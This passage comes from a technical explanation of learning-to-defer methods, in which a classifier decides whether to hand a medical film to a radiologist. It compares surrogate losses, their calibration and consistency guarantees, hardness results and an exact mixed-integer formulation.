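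In practice, the designer tunes $w$ on held-out data. Retraining for every value is slow, so Mozannar and Sontag suggest training on about 80% of the data with $w=1$ and then fine-tuning on the remaining 20% with each candidate value between 0 and 10. For each value, the designer also adjusts how far the deferral score must exceed the highest label score before the system defers. This threshold can undo some of the excess deferral that a low $w$ causes.

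### The mixture-of-experts loss on CIFAR-10

The older loss, based on the work of Madras and colleagues, treats the system as a mixture of two deciders. With $\pi(x)$ as the weight that the deferral rule gives the expert, the version that Mozannar and Sontag analysed is

$$-(1-\pi(x))\ln p_y(x)+\pi(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\},$$

where the softmax now covers only the $K$ labels. Whatever the value of $\pi$, the best outputs for the classifier are the class probabilities. Substituting them gives an expected loss at $x$ of

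$$(1-\pi)\,H(\eta)+\pi\,(1-\alpha),\qquad H(\eta)=-\sum_k\eta_k\ln\eta_k .$$

$H(\eta)$ is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label is. The expression is linear in $\pi$, so its minimum is at one end of $\pi$'s range. The system defers when the expert's error, $1-\alpha$, is below the entropy. The optimal rule instead defers when the expert's error is below the classifier's error, $1-\max_k\eta_k$. The entropy is never smaller than the classifier's error, because $-\ln\eta_k\ge 1-\eta_k$ for every label. So with unlimited data, the only mistake the system can make under this loss is to defer too often.

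Mozannar and Sontag implemented the approach for the same simulated experts on CIFAR-10, where it did the opposite and almost never deferred to those who knew one to seven classes. Its accuracy was 90.4% with each of them, about what the classifier achieved alone. With the expert who knew seven classes, the softmax surrogate reached 96.5% at $w=1$. With the experts who knew eight and nine classes, the mixture system deferred about halfway through training and reached 94.5% and 95.1%, but it had stopped deferring by the end.

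Mozannar and Sontag attribute this to the network memorising the training images. Its loss on them fell towards zero, while the expert's loss stayed at 0 for a right answer and about 2.3 for a wrong one (their implementation used a logarithmic loss for the expert too). On the training images, the classifier eventually became at least as good as the expert everywhere, so the deferral rule learned never to defer. They suggest that training the classifier and the deferral rule on different data might help.

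They also present this failure as a sign that Bayes-consistency is crucial. The failure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Bayes-consistency concerns what happens with unlimited data and memorisation is a problem of limited data. The mixture loss did much better in the two-group experiment, where a linear model with ten features could hardly memorise 1,000 cases. It was only 2.01 points behind the softmax surrogate at $w=0$ (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 4.06), which put it about 4 points ahead of the compare-confidence method.

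The softmax surrogate is probably less affected by memorisation because its two terms share one set of probabilities. On a training image that the expert got right, the loss at $w=1$ is smallest when the true label and "defer" each have a probability of one half, even if the network has memorised the label. Training therefore continues to encourage deferral on such images. On a new image of the same kind, the network's label prediction is less certain, so it may spread the label's half over several labels, which leaves "defer" with the highest score.

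Madras and colleagues also describe an optional change to training that stops the deferral rule's gradient from reaching the classifier. The classifier then still predicts well on its own, which is useful if the expert is unavailable. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the change also prevents the classifier from adapting to the expert.

### Other costs and other base losses

Cross-entropy is not essential to the construction. Mao and colleagues derive a more general loss directly from the system loss. Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of deferring, between 0 and 1, and let $h(x)$ now stand for the chosen action, which may be $\perp$. The system loss on one case is

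$$\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq\perp\}+c(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=\perp\}.$$

A system that defers has not announced the true label, so $h(x)\neq y$ holds whenever $h(x)=\perp$. The first product therefore equals $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}-\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=\perp\}$, and the whole expression becomes

$$\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+(1-c(x,y))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq\perp\}-(1-c(x,y)).$$

The last term does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The other two are ordinary classification errors, one with $y$ as the correct class and one with "defer" as the correct class. Replacing each with a smooth classification loss $\ell$ gives

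$$\ell(h,x,y)+(1-c(x,y))\,\ell(h,x,\perp).$$

The general loss becomes the softmax surrogate when $\ell$ is cross-entropy and $c$ is the expert's error. At any fixed $x$, its expected value is a positive multiple of the expected loss in an ordinary classification problem with $K+1$ classes. Therefore, if minimizing $\ell$ selects the most likely class in ordinary classification, minimizing the general loss selects the action with the lowest expected loss. Charusaie and colleagues had already proved a similar result for the cost-sensitive formula.

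One alternative for $\ell$ is the mean absolute error, $1-p_y$. Its bound has no square root, so the guaranteed gap in system loss shrinks in proportion to the surrogate gap, but the bound grows with the number of labels. Generalised cross-entropy, $(1-p_y^{\,q})/q$ with $q$ between 0 and 1, lies between ordinary cross-entropy and the mean absolute error. In their 2024 paper, Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared it at $q=0.7$ with ordinary cross-entropy on three datasets. It did better on all three, but by less than half a percentage point each time, over only three runs.

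If the hospital charges a fee for deferring, $c$ can exceed its required limit of 1. With $\beta=0.02$, $c=1.02$ when the radiologist misreads a film, so $1-c$ is −0.02. If $\ell$ is cross-entropy, a network can then lower the loss on that training film without limit by pushing the probability of deferring towards zero. Generalised cross-entropy prevents this because it is at most $1/q$.

Mozannar and Sontag's cost-sensitive formula avoids negative weights, but has a different drawback. When the expert is wrong, deferring has the highest cost, $1+\beta$, and every wrong label gets a weight of $\beta$ because its cost is that much lower. The best action still has the highest probability, but the label probabilities become flatter. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) describes how this makes the classifier underfit and notes that the flattening gets worse as the number of labels grows. Narasimhan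 and colleagues traced the underfitting to the extra weights. Suppose there are 100 labels, the fee is 0.1, the expert is right half the time and the true label is certain. The average weights are 1.05 for the true label, 0.05 for each of the other 99 and 0.45 for deferring. At the minimum, the true label has a probability of only 0.16, compared with 0.67 if there were no fee, so small errors in training can more easily put another action ahead.

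*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) adapts the softmax surrogate to experts whose accuracy changes over time. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The deferral score now also depends on whether the expert was right on recent cases, which a recurrent network (one with a memory) tracks. The optimal rule is the same except that the expert's accuracy at that moment replaces $\alpha(x)$. With simulated experts on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this system was consistently more accurate than one trained on the same loss without any information about time. In use, however, it can observe the expert's accuracy only on cases that it defers and that someone later checks, so if it stops deferring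 to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that the radiologist has recovered.

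## Getting a usable probability that the expert is right

A deferral system can make the right choice between classifier and radiologist on every film without telling the hospital how likely each reading is to be wrong. Suppose it sends a sharp film and a blurred one to the radiologist. On the sharp film, the radiologist is right with probability 0.95 and the classifier with probability 0.90. On the blurred film, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50. Deferring is correct in both cases, but the chance of a wrong reading is 5% for the sharp film and 45% for the blurred one. The hospital may want a second radiologist to read films like the blurred one, and to find them it needs an estimate of the expert accuracy $\alpha(x)$.

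A deferral system also needs a usable probability that the expert is right, $\alpha(x)$, if the consultation fee changes after training. The optimal rule subtracts the fee from $\alpha(x)$ and compares the result with the highest class probability. The outputs of the softmax surrogate loss keep these probabilities in the right order but shrink the gap between them, because each output at the minimum of the loss is the probability divided by $1+\alpha(x)$. Suppose a radiologist is right about a film with probability 0.80 and the classifier with probability 0.75. With a fee of 0.04, the film should go to the radiologist, since 0.76 is more than 0.75. But the two outputs are 0.444 and 0.417, and subtracting the fee from 0.444 gives 0.404, so the film wrongly stays with the classifier.

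### Measuring calibration

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, were the first to study whether deferral systems give sound probabilities. They call an estimate $\hat\alpha(x)$ of the expert's accuracy calibrated if, for every value $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(m=y\mid \hat\alpha(x)=c\big)=c .$$

Among all films with an estimate of 0.7, for example, the radiologist should read 70% correctly. The usual measure of how far an estimate departs from this is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the test cases into bins of similar estimates. If bin $i$ holds a share $b_i$ of the cases, with an average estimate of $e_i$, and the expert is right on a share $c_i$ of them, the error is

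$$\sum_i b_i\,|e_i-c_i| .$$

Suppose a system estimates a 0.9 probability that a radiologist will read each of 600 films correctly, and a 0.7 probability for each of another 400. The radiologist reads 540 of the 600 correctly, which is 90%, but only 220 of the 400, which is 55%. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 6%.

A low calibration error does not guarantee good decisions. The radiologist in this example is right on 76% of all films, so a system that gave every film an estimate of 0.76 would have no calibration error. If the classifier is right on 72% of each group, that system defers every film and gets 76% right. The system with the 6% calibration error defers only the 600 films and gets about 83% right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of language models that defer to busy human experts, therefore measures learning by the loss that poor deferral decisions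 add, not by calibration error.

The average can also hide changes over time. In CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower in the second half of their sessions than in the first. A single estimate of such an annotator's accuracy would be too low at first and too high later, yet its calibration error over the whole session could be zero.

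### Why the softmax estimate can exceed 1

At the minimum of the softmax surrogate, the output for deferring is $p_\perp=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Solving for the expert's accuracy gives

$$\hat\alpha(x)=\frac{p_\perp(x)}{1-p_\perp(x)} .$$

A softmax output can take any value between 0 and 1, and the estimated accuracy $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$ exceeds 1 whenever $p_\perp$ is above one half. An output of 0.6 gives an estimated accuracy of 1.5, and the estimate grows without limit as the output approaches 1.

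This is compatible with Bayes-consistency. At the exact minimum, $p_\perp$ is never above one half, because $\alpha$ is never above 1. But training only gets near the minimum, and the better the expert, the closer the correct $p_\perp$ is to one half. Verma and Nalisnick give the example of an expert who is always right on a case with two equally likely labels. The correct outputs are 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for "defer", so even a slight overshoot in $p_\perp$ gives an estimated accuracy above 1. They suspect that networks often learn to give "defer" nearly all the probability, which leads to the right decision but does not minimize the loss.

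The conversion also magnifies small errors in the network's output. If the network gives 0.494 when the correct output is 0.444, the estimated accuracy is 0.98 instead of 0.80, so a radiologist who misreads one film in five appears to misread one in fifty.

Verma and Nalisnick checked how often the estimated accuracy exceeds 1, using a simulated expert on CIFAR-10. The expert was right on 75% of images from five of the ten classes and on 20% of the others. The estimate was above 1 on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. Clipping these values to 1 makes them valid probabilities but not accurate ones. They imply that the expert is certain to be right, although it often got such images wrong. The expected calibration error after clipping was 7.58%. If the expert was right on at most 75% of the clipped images, they alone should add nearly 10 points of calibration error, which is more than the reported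 total. The image count and the calibration error may therefore come from different runs, or the simulated expert may have been a little better than described.

Using $p_\perp$ itself as the expert's accuracy, without the conversion, gives a much larger calibration error. In another simulation, where the expert was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, the error was 37.15%, compared with 3.32% for the converted estimate. Most of that error follows from the formula. When the expert is always right, the correct value of $p_\perp$ is 0.5, which is 50 points below the expert's actual accuracy, and this applies to 70% of the images.

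Miscalibrated classifiers are often corrected after training by adjusting their probabilities with a simple function fitted to held-out cases. Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to do this for the softmax estimate, because its values can fall outside the range 0 to 1 and every score affects every output.

### The one-vs-all loss

Their solution is to replace the single choice among $K+1$ actions with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no questions. For each label, the question is whether it is the true one. For deferral, it is whether the expert is right. The network still computes the scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$ and $g_\perp$, but each score now passes through its own sigmoid, $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, which turns any number into a probability. With the logistic loss, which they used in their experiments, the one-vs-all surrogate is

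$$-\ln\sigma(g_y)-\sum_{k\neq y}\ln\big(1-\sigma(g_k)\big)-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\ln\sigma(g_\perp)-\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\ln\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big).$$

The term $-\ln\sigma(g_y)$ raises the score of the true label, and the sum lowers the scores of all the other labels. The last two terms raise the deferral score if the expert was right and lower it if the expert was wrong. Suppose a film shows pneumonia, and the three sigmoids give 0.7 for "pneumonia", 0.2 for "no pneumonia" and 0.6 for the radiologist being right. If the radiologist read the film correctly, the loss is $-\ln 0.7-\ln 0.8-\ln 0.6$, or 1.09. A gradient step on the scores then raises both the "pneumonia" score and the deferral score, and neither increase reduces the other.

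The last two terms are the same cross-entropy that trains the second model in the compare-confidence method, so their expected value is smallest at $\sigma(g_\perp)=\alpha(x)$. The sigmoid therefore estimates the expert's accuracy directly and always lies between 0 and 1. By the same argument, the sigmoid for label $k$ estimates $\eta_k(x)$. Because a higher score always means a higher probability, taking the action with the highest score gives the optimal rule, so the loss is Bayes-consistent.

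In the first CIFAR-10 simulation, the one-vs-all loss had a calibration error of 3.01%, less than half the softmax figure. With the expert who knew seven classes, the error was 1.68%, about half the 3.32% of the converted softmax estimate. Verma and Nalisnick also tested both losses on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin-lesion images in seven categories. Their simulated expert was a network that also received patient information, such as age, and was right on 74% of cases. They compared the distributions of the expert's predicted and true error using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. The distance was 8.02 for one-vs-all and 26.72 for softmax. Two distributions can match even if the predictions are wrong for individual patients, so this test is limited.

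The better estimates did not reduce accuracy. On skin lesions, galaxy images and hate speech, the one-vs-all system was about as accurate as the best alternative, or more accurate. Rescaling its deferral score after training improved system accuracy slightly.

The classifier's terms in this loss do not depend on the expert's answer. The classifier therefore learns from every film equally and can adapt to the radiologist only through shared layers. This makes the classifier more useful when the radiologist is away, but it loses much of the specialisation that can make joint training worthwhile for a small model.

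The one-vs-all loss also does not guarantee normalised class probabilities. The label sigmoids add up to 1 at the exact minimum of the loss, but nothing forces them to do so in a real network. Suppose they give 0.20 for "pneumonia" and 0.90 for "no pneumonia". If missing a pneumonia is five times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should predict pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1/6. The "pneumonia" sigmoid is above that threshold, but the "no pneumonia" sigmoid implies a probability of pneumonia of only 0.10, which is below it. Verma and Nalisnick treat only the highest label's sigmoid as a usable probability. They also warn that one-vs-all training may do worse when data are scarce or some labels are very rare.

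### Is softmax to blame?

In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) argue that the impossible values come from symmetry. A loss is symmetric if it treats all $K+1$ actions alike, so that swapping the scores of two actions swaps their losses. They consider the general loss built earlier from a classification loss $\ell$. Without a fee, this loss is $\ell(h,x,y)+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\ell(h,x,\perp)$. They prove that if $\ell$ is symmetric and consistent, and the expert's accuracy can be recovered from the scores, then the estimate of that accuracy is unbounded.

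The proof uses the fact that a label's probability can be close to 1, but the correct output for deferring is at most one half. A symmetric loss cannot enforce that limit because it treats "defer" like any other label. When one label is nearly certain, swapping its score with the deferral score gives an equally valid output in which "defer" has a probability near 1. Converting that probability gives an estimated expert accuracy far above 1. Any bounded estimate for such a loss must match the unbounded one at every correct solution, so it can only change the impossible values, as clipping does. Clipping an estimate of 1.5 to 1 still leaves it overconfident, and choosing the right lower value would require knowing the expert's accuracy.

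One-vs-all losses can have the same defect. Suppose $\ell$ is an ordinary one-vs-all loss. On a film that the radiologist read correctly, $\ell(h,x,y)$ lowers the deferral score because "defer" is not the true label, while $\ell(h,x,\perp)$ raises it. The sigmoid for deferring then settles at $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, just like the softmax output. The loss of Verma and Nalisnick avoids this because it lowers the deferral score only when the expert is wrong.

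Cao and colleagues therefore kept softmax and made it asymmetric. The class probabilities come from a softmax over the labels alone, and the expert's accuracy has its own formula:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp g_k}{\sum_{j=1}^K\exp g_j},\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\exp g_\perp}{\exp g_\perp+\sum_{j=1}^K\exp g_j-\max_{j\le K}\exp g_j}.$$

Let $R$ be the sum of the exponentials for all labels except the highest-scoring one. The denominator of $\hat\alpha$ is $\exp g_\perp+R$. Both terms are positive, so the estimate lies between 0 and 1. The highest class probability has the same form, with the top label's exponential in place of $\exp g_\perp$. Since $t/(t+R)$ increases with $t$, the estimate exceeds the highest class probability exactly when the deferral score is the highest score.

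For example, suppose the three exponentials are 3 for "pneumonia", 2 for "no pneumonia" and 8 for "defer". The class probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the radiologist's estimated accuracy is 8/(8+2), or 0.8. With the ordinary softmax, the same scores would give "defer" a probability of 8/13, which implies an impossible accuracy of 1.6 for the radiologist.

The training loss is cross-entropy on the true label plus a yes-or-no loss on whether the expert is right:

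$$-\ln p_y-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\ln\hat\alpha-\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\ln(1-\hat\alpha).$$

When this loss is at its minimum, $p_k=\eta_k$ and $\hat\alpha=\alpha$. Cao and colleagues also prove that if the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the system loss is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of its minimum. The same bound holds for the classifier's error when it decides every case alone, which matters if the radiologist may be unavailable.

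### How the losses compare in practice

Cao and colleagues compared four losses and capped the estimates from the two symmetric ones at 1. The table gives the expected calibration error for the expert's accuracy, in per cent, averaged over five runs. The CIFAR-100 expert is simulated and is right on 75% of images from 60 of the 100 classes. ImageNet-16H contains photographs with added noise.

| Data | Softmax | Symmetric one-vs-all | One-vs-all of Verma and Nalisnick | Asymmetric softmax |
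|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 18.70 | 7.47 | 6.10 | 5.58 |
| Hate speech | 3.95 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.53 |
| ImageNet-16H | 22.92 | 11.68 | 11.57 | 8.13 |
| CIFAR-10H | 6.64 | 2.46 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays | 6.69 | 6.73 | 3.98 | 3.87 |

The asymmetric softmax has the lowest error in every row, though its lead over the one-vs-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick is often tiny. The two one-vs-all columns best test the symmetry argument, since both losses use sigmoids. Removing the symmetry clearly helps on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10H, but makes almost no difference on hate speech and ImageNet-16H, where the symmetric version already achieves most of the improvement over softmax. Symmetry explains why impossible values can occur, but it does not explain all of the poor calibration.

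The asymmetric softmax also deferred much less in the CIFAR-100 experiment. It kept 93% of images and had a system error of 22.5%, whereas the ordinary softmax kept 60% and had an error of 24.1%. When the experimenters let at most 10% of images go to the expert, the asymmetric softmax's error stayed at 22.5%, while the ordinary softmax's rose to 42.3%. With a better expert, who was right on 94% of images from the same number of classes, and no limit on deferral, the ordinary softmax had a slightly lower error (18.7% against 19.3%), but it sent 60% of images to the expert, compared with 15% for the asymmetric softmax.

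The asymmetric softmax's estimate of the expert's accuracy still depends on the label scores. Suppose the exponentiated scores are 9 and 1 for the labels and 4 for "defer", so the estimated accuracy is 4/5. If training raises the 1 to 2, the estimate falls to 4/6, even though there is no new information about the expert. Montreuil and colleagues show that errors in predicting the expert also affect the updates to the label scores, an effect that can grow with the number of experts.

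Their own loss removes this link by combining a softmax over the labels with a separate sigmoid for the expert. For a single expert with score $s$, it is

$$-\ln p_y-\lambda\Big(\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\ln\sigma(s)+\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\ln\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\Big),$$

where $\lambda>0$ sets how much weight the expert's part gets. If the classifier and the expert's sigmoid use separate networks, minimizing this loss is the same as training each network on its own, which is the compare-confidence method. With a shared network, the two parts influence each other only through the shared layers.

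### What a user can read off

Minimizing any of the four consistent losses below leads to the optimal decision, but the losses differ in which probabilities they provide.

| Loss | Decision | Expert's accuracy | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax surrogate, $w=1$ | Highest score | $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, which can exceed 1 | Yes, after dividing the label outputs by $1-p_\perp$ |
| One-vs-all (Verma and Nalisnick) | Highest score | Sigmoid of the deferral score | Only for the likeliest label |
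| Asymmetric softmax | Highest score | Its own formula, always between 0 and 1 | Yes |
| Softmax with a separate sigmoid | Highest probability | Sigmoid of the expert's score | Yes |

A hospital that only needs to route films can use any of these losses. To flag films that need a second radiologist, it needs a loss that gives a bounded estimate of the expert's accuracy, and it should still check that estimate on recent cases. If it also weighs a missed pneumonia more heavily than a false alarm, it needs class probabilities as well. Of these losses, only the asymmetric softmax and the softmax with a separate sigmoid provide both.

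## Guarantees when the model class is limited

The consistent losses described so far lead to the optimal rule if training can search over all possible functions. A hospital with 1,000 films read by one radiologist will search over far fewer functions. It may fit a linear model, or take a large network trained on other data and refit only the last layer, which is also linear. Mozannar and colleagues argue for small models in this situation because expert answers are expensive and people can interpret a linear model through its features.

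The proof that the softmax surrogate is Bayes-consistent assumes that the scores for each film can be chosen separately. This isn't possible in a linear model, because one set of weights produces the scores for every film, so correcting the scores for one film changes the scores for many others. The model then has a high surrogate loss on some films, and Bayes-consistency does not ensure that these are the films where a high loss does the least harm to the system.

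Mozannar and colleagues proved this with a small counterexample. An X-ray version of it has three labels (healthy, pneumonia and collapsed lung) and 1,000 films of four kinds.

| Kind of film | Number | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with support devices | 375 | Always right |
| Healthy, without devices | 125 | Always wrong |
| Pneumonia | 250 | Always wrong |
| Collapsed lung | 250 | Always wrong |

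The model has four outputs, the three labels and "defer", and each can respond to only one kind of film. An output scores $s$ on that kind and 0 on all others, with the same $s$ for every output. A perfect system exists, in which "defer" responds to healthy films with devices, "healthy" responds to healthy films without devices, and each of the other two labels responds to its own kind.

Training on the softmax surrogate leads to a different system, in which both "defer" and "healthy" respond to the 375 films with devices. No output responds to the 125 healthy films without devices, so the three labels tie, and choosing among them at random gets about 83 of these films wrong. This happens because the term $-\ln p_y$ applies even to films that the system defers. The perfect system gives "healthy" a low probability on the 375 films it defers, and this term grows as it defers them more confidently.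 Its average loss can't fall below 1.22, while the flawed system's falls towards 0.69 as $s$ grows.

### Two guarantees for a restricted class

Let $\mathcal{H}$ now stand for a class of models $f$ that each fix both a classifier and a deferral rule. A surrogate loss is realizable consistent for $\mathcal{H}$ if, whenever some model in $\mathcal{H}$ has a system loss of zero,

$$\hat f\in\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}L_{\text{sur}}(f)\quad\text{implies}\quad L(\hat f)=0.$$

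If the class contains a perfect system, minimizing the surrogate loss within the class finds one. The guarantee doesn't apply if every system in the class makes some errors, as is usual with real radiologists.

An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound covers every distribution of cases. Write $L^*(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest system loss in the class and $L^*_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest surrogate loss. The bound is

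$$L(f)-L^*(\mathcal{H})+M(\mathcal{H})\;\le\;\Gamma\big(L_{\text{sur}}(f)-L^*_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal{H})+M_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

for every $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$, where $\Gamma$ is a concave function that never decreases and has $\Gamma(0)=0$. The term $M$ is the minimizability gap. If $L(f\mid x)$ is the expected loss on films with features $x$, then

$$M(\mathcal{H})=L^*(\mathcal{H})-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal{H}}L(f\mid x)\Big],$$

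and $M_{\text{sur}}$ has the same form with the surrogate loss. The gap is the extra loss from having to use one model for all films instead of picking the best member of the class for each film.

When $\mathcal{H}$ contains all functions, both gaps are zero and the bound implies Bayes-consistency. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) states that for a restricted class, the gap is generally not zero but never exceeds the approximation error, the amount by which the best model in the class falls short of the best possible function. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes these bounds as stronger than consistency because they are quantitative, whereas consistency only describes a limit.

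The counterexample shows how a gap can make the bound useless. On a healthy film with devices, the softmax surrogate is at least $2\ln 2$, or 1.39, which it approaches when "healthy" and "defer" each have a probability near one half. On every other film it can approach 0. Choosing the best model for each film would therefore give an average of 0.375 × 1.39, or 0.52. The best single model approaches 0.69, so the gap is 0.17. With $\Gamma(t)=2\sqrt{2t}$, the function given earlier for this loss, the bound allows a system loss of about 1.2 even after perfect training, but an error rate can never exceed 1.

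In ordinary classification, an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound does imply realizable consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) show that the gap for cross-entropy vanishes if the class contains a perfect classifier and allows its scores to be multiplied by any number. Multiplying those scores by a large number sends the loss towards zero on every film at once, so one model does as well as a separate choice for each film. This argument fails for deferral because the softmax surrogate can't reach zero on a film that the expert reads correctly. Mao, Mohri and Zhong note in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) that the gap may remain even when a perfect deferral system exists.

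Realizable consistency also doesn't imply an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound. The mixture-of-experts loss of Madras and colleagues is realizable consistent but not Bayes-consistent, so it can't have such a bound.

### Why even a perfect linear pair is hard to find

When a perfect linear classifier exists, linear programming finds one in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. Adding a linear deferral rule makes the problem much harder. The hardness theorem of Mozannar and colleagues covers two labels and any constant $\varepsilon>0$. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear classifier and linear deferral rule with a combined error rate of at most $1/2-\varepsilon$, even if a perfect pair exists. (RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time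 if it may sometimes answer "no" wrongly but never "yes".) Always predicting the more common label already gives an error rate of at most one half, so unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error rate below one half by any constant margin.

The proof starts from an older problem about halfspaces. A halfspace is everything on one side of a line, a plane or the equivalent in higher dimensions. In this problem, each point has label 1 if it lies in both of two unknown halfspaces, $A$ and $B$, and 0 otherwise. The task is to find two halfspaces that reproduce the labels.

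This becomes a deferral problem if we keep the points and labels and add an expert who always answers 0. Suppose the classifier answers 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside it, and the deferral rule hands over every point outside $B$. The pair then makes no errors, because the expert's 0 is correct outside $B$, and inside $B$ the classifier answers 1 exactly when the point is also in $A$. Conversely, any linear classifier and deferral rule give two halfspaces that make exactly the same errors on the older problem, so an efficient algorithm for deferral would solve the older problem efficiently.

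*Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) reviews earlier hardness results for the older problem. Blum and Rivest showed that finding two halfspaces that make no errors is NP-hard, and Khot and Saket extended the hardness to error rates just below one half. Khot and Saket's result holds even if the algorithm may combine any fixed number of halfspaces in any way, according to Ghoshal and Saket (2019) in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces*.

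Mozannar and colleagues also cover the case where the best linear pair makes a few errors. If the expert is always wrong, deferring never helps, and the task becomes finding a single linear classifier from slightly noisy labels. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably achieve accuracy above one half in this case either.

We can conclude less from the theorem about algorithms that may return something other than a linear pair, such as a neural network. For the older problem, *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) reports that researchers had neither a polynomial-time algorithm of that kind nor evidence that none exists. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (2026) has since given the first algorithm for two halfspaces that runs in less than exponential time in the number of features. The theorem is also about the worst case. Its proof uses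 points arranged to be as difficult as possible and an expert who ignores the film, and a hospital's data may be much easier.

### Solving small problems exactly

For small data sets, Mozannar and colleagues find the best pair of linear classifier and linear deferral rule directly with a mixed-integer linear program, which minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Suppose there are $n$ training films with $d$ features each and labels $y_i$ of −1 or 1. The classifier has weights $a$, and the deferral rule has weights $b$. For each film $i$, the binary variable $r_i$ is 1 if the system defers the film, and the binary variable $t_i$ is 1 if the classifier would get it wrong.

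The number of training errors is the sum of $(1-r_i)\,t_i+r_i\,\mathbf{1}\{m_i\neq y_i\}$ over all films. The expert's errors are known from the data, but $(1-r_i)\,t_i$ multiplies two unknowns, which a linear program doesn't allow. Since both are 0 or 1, the product equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$. A third variable $\phi_i$ can take its place:

$$\min\;\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi_i+r_i\,\mathbf{1}\{m_i\neq y_i\}\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\phi_i\ge t_i-r_i,\quad\phi_i\ge 0.$$

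Two more conditions connect the binary variables to the weights:

$$K t_i\ge\gamma-y_i\,a^\top x_i,\qquad K(r_i-1)+\gamma r_i\;\le\; b^\top x_i\;\le\; K r_i+\gamma(r_i-1).$$

Here $K$ is an upper limit on the size of the scores, and $\gamma$ is a small positive number that keeps them away from zero. If the classifier's score has the wrong sign, the first condition forces $t_i$ to be 1. The second condition puts the deferral score between $\gamma$ and $K$ if $r_i=1$, and between $-K$ and $-\gamma$ if $r_i=0$.

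The program has $2n$ binary variables, $n+2d$ continuous variables and $4n$ constraints. For 1,000 films with 30 features, that is 2,000 binary variables, 1,060 continuous variables and 4,000 constraints. Commercial solvers can handle fairly large programs, but the hardness theorem implies that some will take a very long time. In experiments by Mozannar and colleagues, the number of training cases limited speed the most.

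The program lets the hospital add its own linear constraints, such as a cap on the share of films that go to the radiologist or equal error rates for two groups of patients. These constraints hold exactly on the training data but not necessarily on new films. The solution can also overfit, so Mozannar and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights.

On simulated data, the best linear pair had a test error of 7.5%. With 1,000 training cases, the program's solution had an error of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the softmax surrogate, the best of the earlier methods.

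### A loss that does not penalize deferring

A larger data set needs a loss that gradient descent can minimize. Mozannar and colleagues proposed one in 2023, and the 2024 paper by Mao, Mohri and Zhong gives a simple way to derive it. Let $c$ again be the cost of deferring a case, and let $h$ be the action that the system takes. The system loss on one case equals

$$c\,\mathbf{1}\{h\neq y\}+(1-c)\,\mathbf{1}\{h\neq y\text{ and }h\neq\perp\}.$$

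We can check this for each possible action. If the system announces the true label, both terms are zero. If it defers, only the first term remains and the loss is $c$. If it announces a wrong label, the loss is $c+(1-c)$, or 1.

To make the expression smooth, replace each indicator with the negative logarithm of the probability of avoiding that mistake. The first indicator becomes $-\ln p_y$. The second becomes $-\ln(p_y+p_\perp)$, since either announcing the true label or deferring avoids it. When $c$ is the expert's error, it is either 0 or 1, so only one of the two terms applies to each case, and the loss is

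$$-\ln\big(p_y+\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,p_\perp\big).$$

This is the realizable surrogate. Mozannar and colleagues multiply it by 2 and use base-2 logarithms so that it is never below the system loss, but constant factors don't change where the minimum is.

The realizable surrogate is ordinary cross-entropy on a film that the radiologist misread, but on a film that the radiologist read correctly it depends only on the sum $p_y + p_\perp$. Suppose that, on a correctly read film, the system gives "defer" a probability of 0.90 and the true label 0.05. The realizable surrogate is then $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.05, and swapping the two probabilities would not change it. The softmax surrogate is $-\ln 0.05-\ln 0.90$, or 3.10, and nearly all of that comes from the label term, even though the system defers and does not output a label. With the realizable surrogate, a small classifier does not have to fit the films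 that the radiologist reads well and can use its capacity on the others.

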